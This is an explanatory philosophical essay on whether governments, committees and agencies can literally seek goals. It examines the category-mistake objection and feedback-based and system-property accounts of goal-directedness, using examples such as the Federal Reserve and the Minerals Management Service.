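# Can a Government Seek a Goal? Collective Goal Seeking and the Category-Mistake Objection

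## What does it mean to say that a government seeks a goal?

Collective goal seeking is the pursuit of an outcome by a group or organisation of people, such as a committee, a firm, a legislature or a state. People often say that such bodies have goals, and philosophers and social scientists disagree about what this means. Some take it literally. Others hold that only beings with minds can pursue anything. On this view, a sentence about what a government wants is either a loose way of talking about particular people or an error. A *collective* is any group or organisation that a speaker treats as one unit, and a *goal-directed predicate* is a phrase like "seeks", "aims at" or "is trying to", used to say that something is directed at an outcome.

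Three ordinary sentences give an idea of the range:

1. The central bank is trying to hold inflation at 2 per cent.
2. Congress intended the statute to cover this case.
3. The state wants security.

Officials speak of governments and their parts as having beliefs, goals, intentions and wants. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the central bank of the United States), told reporters in October 2026 that its rate-setting committee "believes" more information will help it bring inflation back to "the 2 percent goal", and that the committee "will deliver price stability" (*Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law does not let the president impose tariffs. One reason given in the official summary, which a court officer writes and which is not part of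 the opinion, is that Congress would have said so expressly "had Congress intended" to hand over that power. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) has a chapter headed "What Should the United States Want?", and its first answer is the country's survival and safety.

Trying, intending and wanting are less alike than they look. Trying is an ongoing activity, so somebody has to be taking steps. Intending involves a plan, and in the tariff case the plan would have to belong to two chambers that voted in 1977 and whose members have nearly all left since. Wanting requires the least, since one can want something without acting on it, but here the subject that wants is a country of more than 300 million people.

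### Five readings

Take the central bank. Someone who says that its committee is trying to hold inflation at 2 per cent could mean any of the following:

1. All the members have that goal, or most of them do.
2. The members have it jointly, as something they are doing together.
3. The people in charge have it.
4. The committee itself has it, whatever is true of the members one by one.
5. Nothing literally has it, and the sentence is a figure of speech.

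The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* illustrates the figure-of-speech reading with the sentence "The Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low," which on that reading is useful but strictly speaking false. The entry lists some reasons why philosophers in the field have mostly disliked this reading. Courts hold tobacco companies literally responsible for what they did. Talk of what groups want helps people predict what groups will do. And if the reading were right, journalists, lawyers and social scientists would routinely be spreading falsehoods. These reasons are not decisive, and the entry grants that false theories sometimes explain things well. But rejecting the figure-of-speech reading does not require accepting a group mind either, because facts about the members might make the sentence literally true.

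The simplest such fact is that most members have the goal. Philosophers call this a summative account, and the encyclopedia credits one version to Anthony Quinton. It seems to fit the central bank quite well. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's January 2026 meeting, all participants supported the statement of longer-run goals, and the committee reaffirmed it unanimously. Supporting a statement in a meeting is not quite the same as having the goal, but it is about the best public evidence available that members have it.

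The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued against the simple account, on which a group believes whatever most of its members believe. If every member of a philosophy department thinks eating meat is immoral, but each keeps quiet for fear of the others, it would be odd to say that the department thinks so. A defender of the account could require that the majority view also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Gilbert replies with the example of a company whose dress code committee and phone system committee happen to have the same members. All of them think spandex unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others think so, yet the dress code committee can have a view about spandex while the phone committee has none. The same is true of goals. All twelve voters on the Federal Reserve's committee might want to retire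 to the seaside, and know this about each other, without this being a goal of the committee. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Angelo Corlett has defended the simple account against such examples.

The missing element seems to be that the members act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) points out that two people can each plan to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each know of the other's plan, without planning to go together. Michael Bratman has tried to explain the difference, and the stock example is washing the dishes. You and I share an intention to wash them if each of us intends that *we* wash them, each intends to do so because of both those intentions and through detailed plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between us. The plans need not be identical, but if we insist on different brands of detergent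 and neither of us will budge, we do not share the intention.

The committee's October 2026 meeting is a decent test of this. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports a vote of 10 to 2 to keep the benchmark interest rate at 3.75 to 4 per cent, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack preferring to raise it by a quarter of a point. Warsh said the same day that the policymakers are "unambiguous in their commitment to stable prices". If so, they shared an end but disagreed about the means, and the committee could not both hold the rate and raise it. If anything still lets us say that the members sought that end jointly, it is that each presumably also plans to go along with the vote.

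On the joint reading, the goal still belongs to the members. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the Taj Mahal trip, you and I intend the trip, and no third party does. The entry quotes R. G. Collingwood, who wrote that society "has no will but the will of its members".

Both of these readings have difficulty with sentence 3, because a state has members who cannot share its goal. Cripps (2011), in *Collectivities without Intention*, makes this point mainly with families and extends it to states. A baby belongs to the family but has no idea of its purposes, a person with a severe mental disability may never have one, and a teenage rebel understands the purposes but rejects them. Cripps proposes that people form a collectivity when they depend on each other for some goal or fundamental interest, whether or not they admit it. This includes friends who set out to climb Monte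 Rosa together, who share one goal, and strangers washed up on an island, who don't care about each other but each have a separate goal of staying alive that none can achieve alone. One could then read "the state wants security" as saying that its residents, including babies, each need security and can only get it together. That reading stretches the proposal, because Cripps is defining which sets of people form a unit, and needing something is not the same as seeking it.

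When people say that a state seeks a goal, many of them probably just mean that its leaders do. The White House strategy fits this reading, since its introduction describes keeping the country on its present path as the overarching purpose of the president's second administration. The reading fits the central bank less well. Warsh has one vote in twelve and had been chairman for five months in October 2026, whereas the committee first adopted its statement of goals in January 2012. A defender can answer that each set of leaders takes over the goal from the last. With Congress, it is unclear who the leaders would be.

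The remaining reading is that the collective itself has the goal. This claims more than the other readings, because it allows a collective to have a goal that no member has. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes politicians who vote for an abortion ban under pressure from their constituents, though none of them personally believes in it. People would still ascribe the view to the group. Or suppose half of a committee would privately like inflation at 1 per cent and the other half at 3, and they settle on 2 and set interest rates accordingly. Someone who holds the *shorthand view*, that talk of a collective's goals only abbreviates talk of its members' goals and actions, will say that each member has adopted 2 per cent as a compromise and that nothing is left to explain. Someone who thinks the committee cannot have a goal will say that this reading makes what Gilbert Ryle called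 a category mistake, which is to treat a thing as if it belonged to a kind it does not belong to.

### Goals for a collective, and goals on paper

A parent may want a child to become a doctor, whether or not the child adopts that goal. Others often have goals for collectives in the same way. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2026) refers to a "statutory mandate from Congress" to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress set those goals for the central bank, but the committee itself judges that 2 per cent inflation best fits the mandate. If the committee has any goals of its own, 2 per cent inflation is therefore a better candidate than stable prices. The strategy paper's question "What *should* the United States want?" is likewise for people who are choosing a goal for a state, and is not evidence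 that the state already has one.

A collective can adopt a goal set from outside, and the usual sign that it has done so is that it puts the goal in writing. But the goal an organisation puts in writing (its *stated goal*) may differ from the outcome it actually works towards (its *operative goal*).

One example is the Minerals Management Service, an American agency created in 1982 that oversaw offshore oil rigs and also collected the government's revenue from them. Its 2010 budget proposal, as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Minerals Management Service*, gave its mission as managing offshore energy and minerals, and handling mineral revenues for the federal government and American Indians, in a way that would benefit the public, encourage responsible use and "realize fair value". Another publication described the agency as enforcing "the highest safety and environmental standards".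 In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the national commission that investigated concluded that the agency had had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" since its creation, which conflicted sharply with its duty to keep drilling safe.

Safety may have been the agency's stated goal and drilling the goal it acted on, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The mission statement had always included revenue ("realize fair value"), so the documents listed several aims without ranking them. An incentive is also not enough to show a goal, because people sometimes resist incentives. And the commission found that the agency lacked resources, technical expertise and adequate regulations, so its staff may have been trying to make drilling safe without being equipped to do it. Failing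 at a goal can look the same from outside as not having it. To tell them apart, we would need a case where staff could have chosen safety over drilling, and evidence of which they chose.

The Interior Department then replaced the agency and divided its duties. If the mixture of duties had been steering the agency, we would expect the split to change how the government managed oil and gas. Carrigan finds in *Reform in Real Time* that it seems to have changed those processes little. The mixture may still have steered the agency, since habits can persist after a reorganisation, but the finding makes it harder to infer an operative goal directly from an organisation's structure.

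### Sense, truth and coherence

Arguments about whether governments have goals often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions.

One question is whether a sentence like "the committee seeks low inflation" makes sense. "The number seven is thirsty" doesn't make sense, so looking for evidence would be pointless. According to the category objection, the sentence about the committee has the same problem. The usual reason given is that seeking requires *mental states*, such as believing that it is raining, wanting tea or intending to make some.

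Another question is whether the sentence is true. "The Minerals Management Service sought safe drilling above all else" may make sense and still be false. One can also doubt whether the central bank seeks price stability. Consumer prices rose 3.7 per cent in the year to September 2026, and Gioino quotes an economist, Aubrey Woessner, who found the decision to leave rates unchanged "a bit hard to square" with the committee's pledge to restore price stability. Woessner's complaint would be pointless if the committee were not the sort of thing that can pursue price stability or fail to pursue it.

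Another question is whether the collective pursues its goals coherently. An agency can have competing goals and still be coherent, just as a person can want both to save money and to take holidays. It is incoherent if it approves a risky well on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday. Theorists of rational choice describe coherence in terms of *preferences*. To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher, and theorists differ over whether the ranking is an attitude in someone's mind or just a pattern in what the chooser picks. If the preferences are consistent enough, a *utility function* can represent them. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that the chooser can be described as picking the option with the highest number, or the highest average number when the outcome is uncertain. The numbers describe choices, so nobody has to feel them or write them down. Suppose holding interest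 rates has a 60 per cent chance of an outcome with the number 10 and a 40 per cent chance of one with the number 0. The average, or expected, number is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. If raising rates is certain to lead to an outcome with the number 5, a chooser with this utility function holds rates.

These questions are easy to confuse. Someone who says "The government doesn't want anything, half its departments spend their time undoing the work of the other half" is complaining about incoherence, which is also found in plenty of people, and not showing that the idea of a government wanting something is mistaken. Someone who says "Of course the central bank wants low inflation, look at what it does" is giving evidence that the sentence is true, which doesn't answer a person who doubts that it makes sense. The questions are still related. If the sentence makes no sense, we can't check whether it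 is true. And if a body's choices were chaotic enough, an observer might be unable to identify any outcome as its goal, though how much chaos that takes is disputed.

Whether a government seeks a goal is a separate question from whether it is morally responsible or conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues from responsibility to intention, on the grounds that people could not hold a tobacco company responsible for an act unless the company had intended it. Even if that is right, a collective could seek a goal without being responsible, because it could lack something else that blame requires, such as a grasp of moral reasons. Seeking a goal does not obviously require consciousness either. Someone who thinks that all real wanting is conscious will disagree, but will then have to explain what the Federal Reserve's committee was doing when it voted.

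## Why has the claim been called a category mistake?

The phrase "category mistake" comes from an argument about minds. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) attacked the doctrine that the mind is a second, invisible thing that works the body from inside. He traced this doctrine mainly to Descartes and argued that it was a category mistake. Several of the examples he used to explain the term were institutions.

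A foreigner visiting Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and administrative offices, and then asks, "But where is the University?" He assumes the University is another place like the ones he has seen, but Ryle wrote that it is "just the way in which all that he has already seen is organized". A child makes the same mistake at a parade if he watches a division's battalions, batteries and squadrons go by and then asks when the division is coming.

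Ryle cared less about people who don't yet know how to use a word than about people who use it perfectly well and go wrong only when they theorise. His John Doe can talk sensibly about the Average Taxpayer but can't explain why he never meets him in the street, as he might meet Richard Roe. Doe is likely to imagine "a ghost who is everywhere yet nowhere" if he keeps thinking of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen.

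Someone who doubts that governments have goals could argue that a visitor to Washington makes a category mistake if, after seeing the officials, offices and votes, they conclude that the government is a further being that wants things.

### Ryle's tests

One of Ryle's tests is whether "and" can join two expressions without producing a joke. A shopper can say that she bought a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not that she bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. It would also be a joke to say that three things are rising, namely the tide, hopes and the average age of death.

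But these jokes go wrong for different reasons. "Rising" means something different for tides and for hopes, whereas "bought" means the same for a glove as for a pair, and the shopper's only error is to count her gloves twice. That error doesn't suggest that nobody can buy a pair of gloves. Likewise, if it sounds silly to say that the twelve voters and the committee all want low inflation, that could just be because we have counted the voters twice. Nobody would take "The president, the Treasury and the home builders all want lower interest rates" for a joke, which is some evidence that "want" means the same for a person as for a department. The evidence is weak, though, because people can get so used to a figure of speech that they stop noticing it.

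The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* describes a different test from Ryle's earlier work. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is fine and "Saturday is in bed" is absurd, so Ryle and Saturday belong to different categories. By the same test, so do Warsh and his committee, since Warsh can have a headache and the committee can't, except in the sense that all its members have one. But Warsh and the committee can both be in Washington, so belonging to different categories doesn't rule out that the committee, like Warsh, can try to lower inflation. A critic needs to show that "seeks" is like "has a headache" and not like "is in Washington", and pointing out that a government is not a person doesn't show this.

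### Meaningless, or just false?

Ryle thought category mistakes were meaningless, and in the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed. Arthur Prior complained in 1954 that anyone who called them false had to count themselves "among the heretics". W. V. Quine, who also considered them false, attributed the orthodox view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Most linguists still seem to think category mistakes are meaningless, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Category Mistakes* list several recent philosophers who agree, including Fine and Glock.

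One problem for the view is that a sentence can be absurd in one setting and ordinary in another. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker is thinking of a pen, but absurd if the speaker is thinking of the number two. The words mean the same in both cases, so the sentence must be meaningful in both. Similarly, suppose a single governor sets a country's interest rates, and a newspaper writes that whoever sets them wants to bring down inflation. If parliament then hands the job to a committee, the newspaper's sentence might become false, but it would be strange if it became meaningless.

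Philosophers who deny that category mistakes are meaningless can explain them in other ways. "The number two is green" may have a meaning but be neither true nor false, or it may just be false, like "2 + 2 = 5". It may also depend on a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted. "George stopped smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke, and it sounds wrong to anyone who thinks he never did. Ofra Magidor argues that "is green" similarly takes for granted that the thing described has a colour. This would explain why a speaker can remove the absurdity by supplying the missing assumption. "Afterimages have colours too. This one is green" sounds fine, though an afterimage is not a physical object. A speaker could likewise say, "Committees have goals too. This one's goal is low inflation." Someone might well deny the first sentence, but that would be a disagreement about committees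 rather than about English.

If category mistakes are meaningless, a critic can reject the claim that the committee has a goal without knowing anything about the committee. But if they are false, the critic still has to explain why committees can't have goals, since calling the claim a category mistake doesn't explain that.

### Four versions of the objection

People who object to collective goals in this way could have any of four arguments in mind. The simplest, the *meaning version*, is about language:

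1. "Seeks" has a meaning only when a speaker applies it to people and other creatures with minds.
2. A government is not such a creature.
3. So "The government seeks lower inflation" has no meaning.

On the *mind version*, the sentence makes sense but is false:

1. Whatever seeks a goal has mental states, such as wanting something.
2. A government has no mental states of its own.
3. So a government seeks no goal.

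The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that groups can't have states like belief and intention, because they don't seem to have minds or brains. Premise 1 has considerable philosophical support. Silver, in *Group Action Without Group Minds*, reports that nearly every philosophical account of action requires the agent to have mental states. On the standard account, which goes back to Donald Davidson, walking to the fridge is an action if your desire for milk and your belief that there is milk in the fridge caused you to walk there in the right way. Carl Ginet also requires a feeling of acting. Silver replies that philosophers modelled these accounts on individual people and may have built in features that action in general doesn't need. On Silver's own account, action depends on the agent being sensitive to reasons, which a group can be through its members.

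The main statement of premise 2 is in Manuel Velasquez's *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), which argues that people who say a corporation intends something are crediting it only with "as if" intentionality, either to describe it or to prescribe how others should treat it. (Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something, as a wish is directed at what one wishes for.) Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, explains that individual people have real intentionality because each has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally exist. A group has it only in one of two weaker senses. In the descriptive case, we attribute intentions to the group by analogy. In the prescriptive case, which is common in law, somebody declares that we are to treat the group as if it had intentions. On this view, "The committee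 is trying to lower inflation" is a bit like "The car doesn't want to start", while "Had Congress intended" might be prescriptive, as part of a legal convention for reading statutes.

Silver notes that Velasquez accepts that corporations exist and do things, and holds that employees' actions make up what a corporation does. Velasquez also admits that corporate agency would survive if functionalism were true (the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role). He leaves his rejection of functionalism to an endnote, which is not much support for a premise on which the rest of his argument depends.

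The *extra-person version* is the closest to Ryle's visitor:

1. If a government itself has a goal, then it is a further agent beside its officials.
2. There is no further agent. A government is just its officials, organised in a certain way.
3. So a government itself has no goal.

Critics who find this persuasive can take different positions. Stoutland (2008) distinguishes eliminativists from reductionists. Eliminativists think there are no social agents and that talk of agency applies only to individuals. Reductionists allow that groups have intentions and beliefs but define these in terms of the members' own. Quinton (1976), in *Social Objects*, is closer to the reductionists. On his summative view, the Treasury would want lower borrowing because all or most of its officials do.

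Quinton's view rules out a group mind, but it also creates problems for the critic. On this view, "The Treasury wants lower borrowing" is true whenever enough officials want lower borrowing, so nobody who accepts the view can call the sentence meaningless. The view also undermines premise 1 of the extra-person version, because a summary of what officials want doesn't require anyone besides the officials.

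Last, the *choice version*:

1. Seeking a goal involves choosing what to do about it.
2. Only individuals choose.
3. So only individuals seek goals.

This objection is common among people who study organisations. According to the review *Organizational goals*, Richard Cyert and James March observed in 1963 that people have goals but collectivities of people do not, and researchers then put a lot of effort into studying the goals of whoever had most influence over an organisation. In *Microfoundations of Organizational Goals*, Linder and Foss (2018) ask what sense we can make of an organisation's goals, since "only individuals can truly have goals". The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made a related objection to treating the state as a chooser.

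Others reached this objection from ethics. Shortly after the Second World War, commentators were debating whether the German people as a whole bore responsibility for Nazi atrocities. Fourie describes how H. D. Lewis replied that nobody but an individual can do anything or be held to account for it, so people who speak of a group acting are at best abbreviating a long list of things its members did. Lewis thought respect for the dignity of the individual required this view. That may be a good reason not to blame people for what their neighbours did, but it doesn't settle whether a group can make a choice, as when a committee sets an interest rate.

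Premise 2 is obviously true in one sense. Rates stayed the same in October 2026 because particular people voted to hold them, and Velasquez holds that individual members are causally responsible for every corporate act. But each of the twelve voters chose only how to vote, and none had the power to choose the rate alone. If the committee didn't choose the rate either, the critic has to say that the ten people in the majority chose it together, or that nobody did.

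### Is the sentence nonsense?

The meaning version is the easiest of the four to answer. People understand the sentence "The committee is trying to lower inflation", argue about it, as Woessner did over the October decision, and use it to make predictions. An investor who hears that the committee is determined to lower inflation will not expect a rate cut next month, and could be wrong. Nobody would expect anything in particular after hearing that Saturday is in bed. The sentence about the committee can also be sensibly denied. "The committee isn't trying to lower inflation" is a normal accusation, while "The number two isn't green" is about as odd as "The number two is green".

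People can understand figurative language, as when a critic calls a poem pregnant or a waiter says that the ham sandwich left without paying. The manager can even use the waiter's report to predict the evening's takings. So the fact that people understand a sentence doesn't prove that it has a literal meaning.

It might still follow, depending on how metaphors work. On a view that comes from Paul Grice, hearers take in the literal meaning, notice that the speaker can't be trying to convey it, and work out something else. If so, even "The poem is pregnant" has a literal meaning, which is an immediate problem for the meaning version. On Stern's rival account, only some of the words change their meaning, so "pregnant" comes to mean something like "full of ideas", and the whole sentence never needs a literal meaning. Elisabeth Camp raises a difficulty for combining this kind of account with the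 claim that category mistakes are meaningless. Some metaphors are also literally true, such as "Anchorage is a cold city". Either their literal meaning plays no part in how people interpret them, which ignores something useful, or metaphors that are category mistakes work differently from all the others. A critic willing to accept this difficulty could still say that "seeks" is like "pregnant".

If "The committee seeks low inflation" is a metaphor, it should be possible to say what it stands for, just as a waiter can explain that "the ham sandwich" is the customer who ordered it. If it stands for a statement about what the members seek, as Quinton holds, its truth depends on the members. If it means that the committee behaves as if it were seeking low inflation, as Velasquez holds, its truth depends on the behaviour. Either way, the sentence can be checked. The metaphor may also be a dead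 one, like the leg of a table. In that case the committee would really seek low inflation in the sense that the word has now acquired, just as tables really have legs.

I think most readers will agree that the meaning version fails, at least for the sentences people actually use. The critic can still suspect that committees don't seek things in the same sense as people do, which leads to the mind version. A sentence can also sound normal without being true. "The priest is pregnant" sounds absurd to people who assume that all priests are men and ordinary to people who don't. What sounds absurd depends on what people take for granted, and they might be wrong to take for granted that committees can have goals.

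### Which side do Ryle's examples support?

When the child at the parade asks for the division, the answer is that he has been watching it march past, because he has been watching its battalions. Ryle doesn't object to saying that the division marched. Similarly, the visitor's mistake was to count the University alongside the colleges, and telling the visitor that it is not another building doesn't cast doubt on whether it awards degrees and turns down applicants. Ryle makes the same point about minds and bodies. He argues that it is absurd to join "There are mental processes" to "There are physical processes" as if they were two entries in one list, but his argument doesn't show that either statement is absurd on its own.

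In another of his examples, a foreigner at a cricket match sees who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their various jobs. If a committee has a goal, that goal could be like team spirit. Someone who looked for something that seeks the goal, in addition to the people reading forecasts and voting, would be making the foreigner's mistake, but the committee could still have the goal.

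The critic's best example is the Average Taxpayer. The statement that the Average Taxpayer has 1.8 children summarises facts about taxpayers, and can be true although nobody has 1.8 children. Quinton thinks that sentences about groups summarise facts about their members in much the same way. But a government department can sign contracts and lose lawsuits, and the Average Taxpayer can't, so the department seems more like the division. Still, marching is an easy case, because the division marches past if its battalions march past in order, and nothing more is needed. It is much less obvious that if officials do their jobs in order, the government is thereby seeking something.

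Ryle's theory of mind might help the defender of collective goals more than his examples do. He held that when we describe someone as acting carefully or on purpose, we are describing the action itself rather than a hidden episode behind it. The description implies "testable explanatory-cum-predictive assertions" about what the person does and would do. If "seeks" works like this, a committee's lack of a private inner life doesn't prevent it from seeking a goal, because the word doesn't refer to an inner life. A critic who says that a government can't seek anything because nothing goes on inside it is using Ryle's phrase to defend the view of the mind that he wrote his book to refute.

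This argument has limits. Ryle was writing about people, and Place (1999) holds that most, but not all, ordinary psychological concepts are dispositional, meaning that they describe how someone tends to behave. Seeking could be an exception. A critic can also reject Ryle's theory and agree with Davidson, as many philosophers would, that wants and beliefs cause what we do. But that critic can't then rely on Ryle's authority for the objection.

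Each surviving version of the objection therefore needs a premise that Ryle's examples don't supply. The mind version needs the premise that only something with mental states can seek a goal. The extra-person version needs the premise that a collective with a goal would have to be something more than its organised members. The choice version needs the premise that when members' votes settle what a committee does, the committee itself has not chosen anything.

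## Can goal seeking be defined without mentioning minds?

The mind version of the objection relies on a *mentalistic* account of goal seeking, on which only something with mental states can seek a goal. A *non-mentalistic* account defines goal seeking by how a system behaves and how its parts work together, whether or not the system has a mind. People developed these accounts mostly to describe things like torpedoes, kidneys and birds. If such an account is correct, the mind version fails, but a government might still not meet the account's definition of goal seeking.

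### Feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as what systems do when they reduce the gap between how things are and some target.

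In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Norbert Wiener, Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth proposed a general theory that studies any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, ignoring what is inside it. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo homing in on a ship meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition.

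The torpedo works by *negative feedback*: the remaining error controls what it does next. If it is pointing to the left of the ship, it turns right, and it turns less as the error shrinks. If the corrections are too strong, the machine overshoots, corrects even more strongly in the other direction, and swings wider until it misses. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this to damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When a patient with this damage lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

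Feedback can't be all there is to purpose. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, but also classes a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful behaviour without feedback, because the strike is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. The paper doesn't entirely remove minds from the definition either. Its phrase "may be interpreted" implies an interpreter, and it traces the concept of purpose to our awareness of our own voluntary actions.

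### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers tried to define goal seeking without relying on an interpreter. The biologist E. S. Russell had written in 1945 that animals use different means to reach the same end and succeed despite difficulties. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 tried to describe this pattern without words like "end". The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the best-known version in 1961. When he returned to it in 1977, he called it the *system-property view*, because on this view goal-directedness is a property that a system has due to how its parts are organised.

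The view relies on two ideas, which Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines roughly as follows:

- *Plasticity*: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths.
- *Persistence*: a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, whenever a disturbance within a certain range occurs inside or outside it, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes.

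In its basic form, the view is that a system is directed towards an outcome if and only if it is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.

Tugby applies this to a hunting falcon. The falcon heads for any nearby prey from wherever it starts in a field, so it is plastic with respect to catching prey. It is also persistent, because it changes course if the prey runs or something gets in the way. A thermostat set to 20 degrees is also plastic and persistent. It brings the room to 20 whether the room starts at 12 or 17, and it keeps the heater on longer if someone opens a window. Neither description mentions what the falcon or the thermostat wants.

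Tugby's *Teleology* also sets out Nagel's formal definition. Suppose a system S is in a goal state G, and whether it stays there depends on the states of certain parts of S. A *primary variation* is a change in the state of one of these parts that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is directed towards G if, when a primary variation occurs, the other parts change in a way that keeps S in G or returns it to G. To allow for changes in the environment, Nagel added a variable for its state.

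For example, suppose a room at 20 degrees loses heat at a rate of 2 kilowatts. The heater gives out 4 kilowatts when it is on, so the thermostat runs it half the time. Someone opens a window, and the loss rises to 3 kilowatts. If the heater were still on only half the time, the room would cool, so opening the window counts as a primary variation. But the thermostat now runs the heater three quarters of the time (4 × 3/4 = 3), and the room stays at about 20. If the loss rose to 5 kilowatts, the room would cool even with the heater always on.

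Any such system can cope with only a limited range of variations. Nagel therefore held that goal-directedness comes in degrees, depending on how wide that range is. A slightly odd consequence is that fitting a bigger heater makes the whole heating system more goal-directed.

The definition has two advantages. People can test whether a system meets it by disturbing the system and seeing what happens, usually without knowing much about how it works inside. The definition also doesn't require the future to influence the present, an old worry about explaining things by their goals. The room reaches 20 degrees because of earlier events in the thermostat and heater.

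### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and if you flick it on the way down, it takes a different path and still ends up there. So it seems to be plastic and persistent with respect to being at the bottom, but hardly anybody would say that it is seeking the bottom. Pendulums and almost anything else that settles into an equilibrium raise the same difficulty. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, quotes Nagel as admitting that the term "would apply to well nigh all processes" and would therefore be superfluous.

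Nagel's solution was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, or "orthogonal". Within limits, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment. The marble is supposed to fail this test because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that returns it. Nagel contrasted the marble with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, the governor's arms spread and reduce the steam entering the cylinders. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the laws of nature alone don't make one depend on the other.

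It is unclear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau goes through the possibilities. If any two will do, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because its length depends on the local temperature, which is independent of gravity. Yet nobody thinks the rubber band gives the pendulum a goal. If two independent forces must return the system to its goal, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would rule out one of Nagel's own examples, the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, but each responds directly only to the blood, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. Requiring the disturbances to be independent of the corrections is even worse, because it would rule out any thermostat or kidney that works properly, since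 its corrections match the disturbances.

To account for this, Nagel's last version requires disturbances and corrections to be independent *apart from* the match between them that the system itself brings about. The governor meets this condition, since the match disappears when an engineer disconnects the governor. Bedau replies that the marble meets it too. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer comes back when pushed, so the match was due to the bowl's structure.

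The reply looks right. If disconnecting the governor shows that the match came from how the engine was built, smashing the bowl shows the same about the marble. So Nagel's extra condition doesn't exclude the cases he added it to exclude.

Other conditions might do better. Tugby points out that marbles and pendulums are clearly not negative feedback mechanisms. This depends on requiring a feedback mechanism to have something like a sensor, because the force returning the marble does vary with its distance from the bottom, and in that sense its error controls what it does. But a feedback condition would exclude the striking snake as well as the marble. Rosenblueth and colleagues excluded marbles another way, by counting behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplied the energy for it. But they gave a bird's soaring flight as an example of behaviour that fails this test, so the test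 would also exclude a falcon that soars while it hunts.

One can also accept the result and say that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock have defended views of this kind, and Rosenblueth and Wiener counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed in 1950. This fits Nagel's idea that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and the marble's range is narrow, since it won't return to the bowl if someone takes it out. Bedau objects that calling the marble goal-directed goes against common sense, and that a faulty system would count as directed at whatever wrong state it persistently produced. A thermostat stuck at 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal. He concludes that the approach goes wrong by trying to describe goals without any notion of value.

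For someone who only wants to know whether goal seeking requires a mind, the simplest option may be to accept that the marble seeks a goal. But then we learn very little about a system from being told that it seeks a goal, unless we are also told how many kinds of disturbance it can overcome.

### Wanting and programs

*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) compares Nagel's view with those of his two main rivals. One of them, Andrew Woodfield, argued in 1976 that our core concept of goal-directedness involves wanting to achieve something. He thought we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state similar enough to wanting. His account is mentalistic but permissive. A cat's hunting would fall under the core concept if cats have wants, and a torpedo's behavior might fall under the broader one.

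Nagel replied that a tadpole's development into a frog is goal-directed, and that whatever in the tadpole's genetic material guides that development is not usefully similar to a desire or a belief. He objected more generally that mentalistic accounts can't make sense of goals in organisms without intentions, in parts of organisms or in machines.

Okasha thinks Nagel is right about the tadpole, but that biologists who talk about goals may still be describing nature on the model of themselves. Woodfield's supporters could also deny that a growing tadpole has a goal. Anyone who thinks all goal seeking involves wanting can accept that kidneys and tadpoles don't seek anything, so Nagel's argument works only for people who already accept that his examples are cases of goal seeking.

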